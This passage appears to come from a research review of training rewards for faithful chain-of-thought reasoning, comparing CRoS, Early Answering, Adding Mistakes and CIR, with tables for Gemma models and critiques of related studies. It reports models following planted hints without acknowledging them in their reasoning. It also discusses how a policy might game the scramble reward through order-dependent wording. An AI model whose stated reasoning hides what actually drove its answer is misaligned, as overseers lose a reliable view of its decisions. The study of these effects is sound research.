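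Yu and colleagues found the reverse for CIR, with more chains containing concrete steps and calculations. They used different models and tasks and a much tighter length limit, so CIR's harm probably depends on the setting.

A direct test of the measures supports CRoS less than its developers suggest. They inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in a chain, reasoning that the sentence's position should not affect the score. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for Early Answering, from 0.36 to 0.54 for Adding Mistakes and from 0.07 to 0.12 for CRoS. CRoS has the narrowest range, but its scores are also the smallest, and its highest score is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for Adding Mistakes.

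### Results on familiar and unseen puzzles

The main experiment trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 12,000 Reasoning Gym puzzles. Half are about relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues, and half involve filling in a grid so that its rows and columns add up to given totals. The tests used new puzzles of both types, plus five types left out of training, including Countdown and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. All figures are percentages.

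| Training reward | Familiar puzzles | Unseen, 100 per dataset | Unseen, 500 per dataset | Reasoning quality | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| Answers only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| Early Answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 4.8 |
| CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 10.7 |
| Adding Mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 16.1 |
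| SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 37.9 | 13.3 |
| CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 34.0 |

On familiar puzzles, CRoS tied with Adding Mistakes and with answer rewards alone. On unseen puzzles, it led the best alternative by 3 points with 100 problems per dataset, but by only 1.3 points with 500. Chance could produce a gap of that size, and the paper reports no repeated training runs of CRoS to show how much the results vary.

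CRoS again had an advantage with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma. It averaged 53.6 percent across five difficulty levels of the unseen puzzles, compared with 50.6 for answer rewards alone and 48.9 for Adding Mistakes. At the hardest level, answer rewards alone scored 34.0 percent and CRoS scored 32.6.

The measure of reasoning quality counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K sampled solutions has both the right answer and reasoning that a judge model accepts. The table averages this measure over values of K from 1 to 128. With a single sample, CRoS scored 19.4 percent and answer rewards alone scored 18.8 percent. But the CRoS model also got more answers right, 45.8 percent against 44.2 percent. In both cases the judge accepted the reasoning behind about 42 percent of the correct answers, the same share as before training. At this size, CRoS therefore produced more correct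 answers, but the reasoning behind them was no more likely to be sound. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the share was 46 percent with answer rewards and 51 percent with CRoS, although Adding Mistakes reached 54 percent.

The hint test added a wrong answer to a question, for instance as the opinion of a Stanford professor. When the model dropped its correct answer for the suggested one, a judge model checked whether the chain acknowledged the hint. CRoS raised the rate of acknowledgment to 34.0 percent. It still led under a stricter keyword test, with 26.0 percent against 13.3 percent for answer rewards alone.

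However, the CRoS model also followed hints more often: 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent after training on answers alone and 10.6 percent before training. If these rates cover the same kinds of question as the acknowledgement test, the CRoS model followed a hint without acknowledging it about 14 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the model trained on answers alone. The CRoS model was also less likely than the answer-only model to decline questions that have no answer.

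### Finding an answer without following the argument

CRoS can work only if scrambling changes the frozen model's confidence. Chen and colleagues, whose shuffling experiment appeared earlier, give reason to doubt that it always does. They also masked or removed parts of the chains to find out what models rely on to extract an answer. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's percentage accuracy on AIME 2025.

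| Change to the chain | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| Letters deleted | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Answer masked | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Letters and answer masked | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| Letters masked, question removed | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Digits masked | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking every occurrence of the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model had often just looked it up in the chain. Shuffling the lines of the masked chains lowered accuracy by only 2 more points, so the model could usually rebuild the answer from the remaining numbers and words in any order. Order mattered much more when other clues were missing. Without the words or the question, shuffling lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 54.0 percent.

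Even shuffling all the words in a chain left the three models with accuracies between 62 and 90 percent. Shuffling the tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, was the only shuffle that brought them down to 16 percent or less. When the lines were in order, adding the false statement "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy. When the lines were shuffled, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 86.3 percent.

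Extracting an answer is a different task from judging whether the argument for it is valid. CRoS also relies on extraction, but its measure can detect effects of order that an accuracy test misses. If scrambling lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.95 to 0.70, the model will still usually give that answer, so accuracy may not change, but F is 0.31.

A fall in probability may have a simpler cause than broken logic. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found that very small models tend to copy the last number before the answer. Shuffling all the steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school math. Keeping the answer step at the end while shuffling the rest recovered 99 percent of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 93 percent for Llama. When Liu replaced the answer with a wrong number, accuracy fell to about 8 percent for both models, even though the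 intermediate steps were still correct.

Since a CRoS scramble usually moves the last line, F may partly measure the answer's position. This problem could be smaller in the CRoS experiments than in Liu's. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied wrong numbers much less often than smaller models did, and Gemma-3-4B falls between the two sizes. Shuffling also did more damage on logic puzzles with letter answers, which had no final number to copy. Scrambling every line except the last would show how much of F comes from moving the answer.

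Kim and Kim (2026) offer weaker evidence in *Reasoning or Fluency?* that model probabilities depend little on order. They picked the best of ten solutions using a model's confidence in the text. In their table, shuffling the sentences before scoring lowered average accuracy by about 2 points for two models and raised it by about 2 for a third. The body of the paper gives different averages for the same experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

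### Fragile wording and independent steps

CRoS could reward a policy for writing lines that make sense only in context. Here are two correct versions of the four-line bill:

- The pens cost 12. The books cost 10. The pens and books together cost 22. The change from 30 is 8.
- Four pens at 3 each make 12. Add 10 to that. Take the result from 30. That leaves 8.

Scrambling the first version leaves every line understandable. Scrambling the second makes "that" and "the result" lose their meaning, so the answer probably becomes less likely and F rises. The second version would then earn the larger bonus, although the first is easier to check. The CRoS experiments measured chain length, informative steps and self-correction, but not whether lines could stand alone, so we do not know whether training pushed the policies towards wording that depends on the order of the lines.

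A chain can also depend on its order and still be wrong. If a solution reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out, scrambling its steps may disrupt it as much as it would disrupt a sound solution, so the flawed solution can earn the same bonus.

Independent steps create a different problem, because CRoS doesn't check which steps depend on which. Its correlation threshold works well for the four-line bill. Swapping pens and books leaves a correlation of 0.67, so CRoS rejects that harmless swap as a scramble, and every scramble it accepts breaks a dependency. But if the bill has six separate items and a total, reversing the items gives a correlation of −0.43, which passes the threshold although the argument is still sound. About 9 percent of the seven-line orders that pass keep the total last and are therefore valid.

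These harmless scrambles are a minority, but the others may do little damage too, since they only move the total ahead of some of its items. A solution made of independent calculations will therefore tend to rank below one in which every line builds on the last. When both are correct, the first is penalized for a sound structure, and the policy may learn to avoid that structure.

Reorderings that respect the dependencies between steps, like those in EST-PRM, could reduce both problems. The score would be the average ℓ over these reorderings minus the average ℓ over reorderings that break a dependency. Where several orders are allowed, fragile wording would lower both averages, so a chain would gain less from it. Such a score would need a reliable record of the dependencies, and it would still depend on a model that responds when they are broken.

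### Training a model to restore the order

Scrambled steps can also serve as an exercise. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, gave a policy the shuffled steps of a solution and asked for the original order. The reward is the share of steps it puts in the right position:

reward = 1 − (steps in the wrong position / all steps)

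Nobody has to label the steps, because the original solution supplies the target. But only the original order earns the full reward. For the three-step bill, the valid order "books, pens, total" earns one third because only the total is in its original place. The invalid order "pens, total, books" also earns one third. A small mistake can also reduce the reward to 0. If the policy moves the first of ten steps to the end and keeps the rest in sequence, every position is wrong.

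The paper's own example, a proof about exchanging a derivative and an integral, has this problem. Two neighbouring steps state separate conditions for the theorem that comes next. Either could go first, but a policy that swapped them would lose a third of the reward.

Wang and colleagues first trained policies on a mixture of this exercise and one that asked them to fill in missing formulas, then trained them on checked answers. Compared with training on checked answers alone, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Much of the paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 9.86 percent, comes from AIME 2025, where the Qwen model's rise from 2.03 to 2.76 percent counts as a gain of 36 percent.

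Wang and colleagues did not test the reordering exercise without the other exercise, so its separate contribution is unknown. The reordering exercise also uses solutions that the policy did not write. When the policy writes its own, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution with its steps in a broken order earns as much as a sound one with the same final answer.
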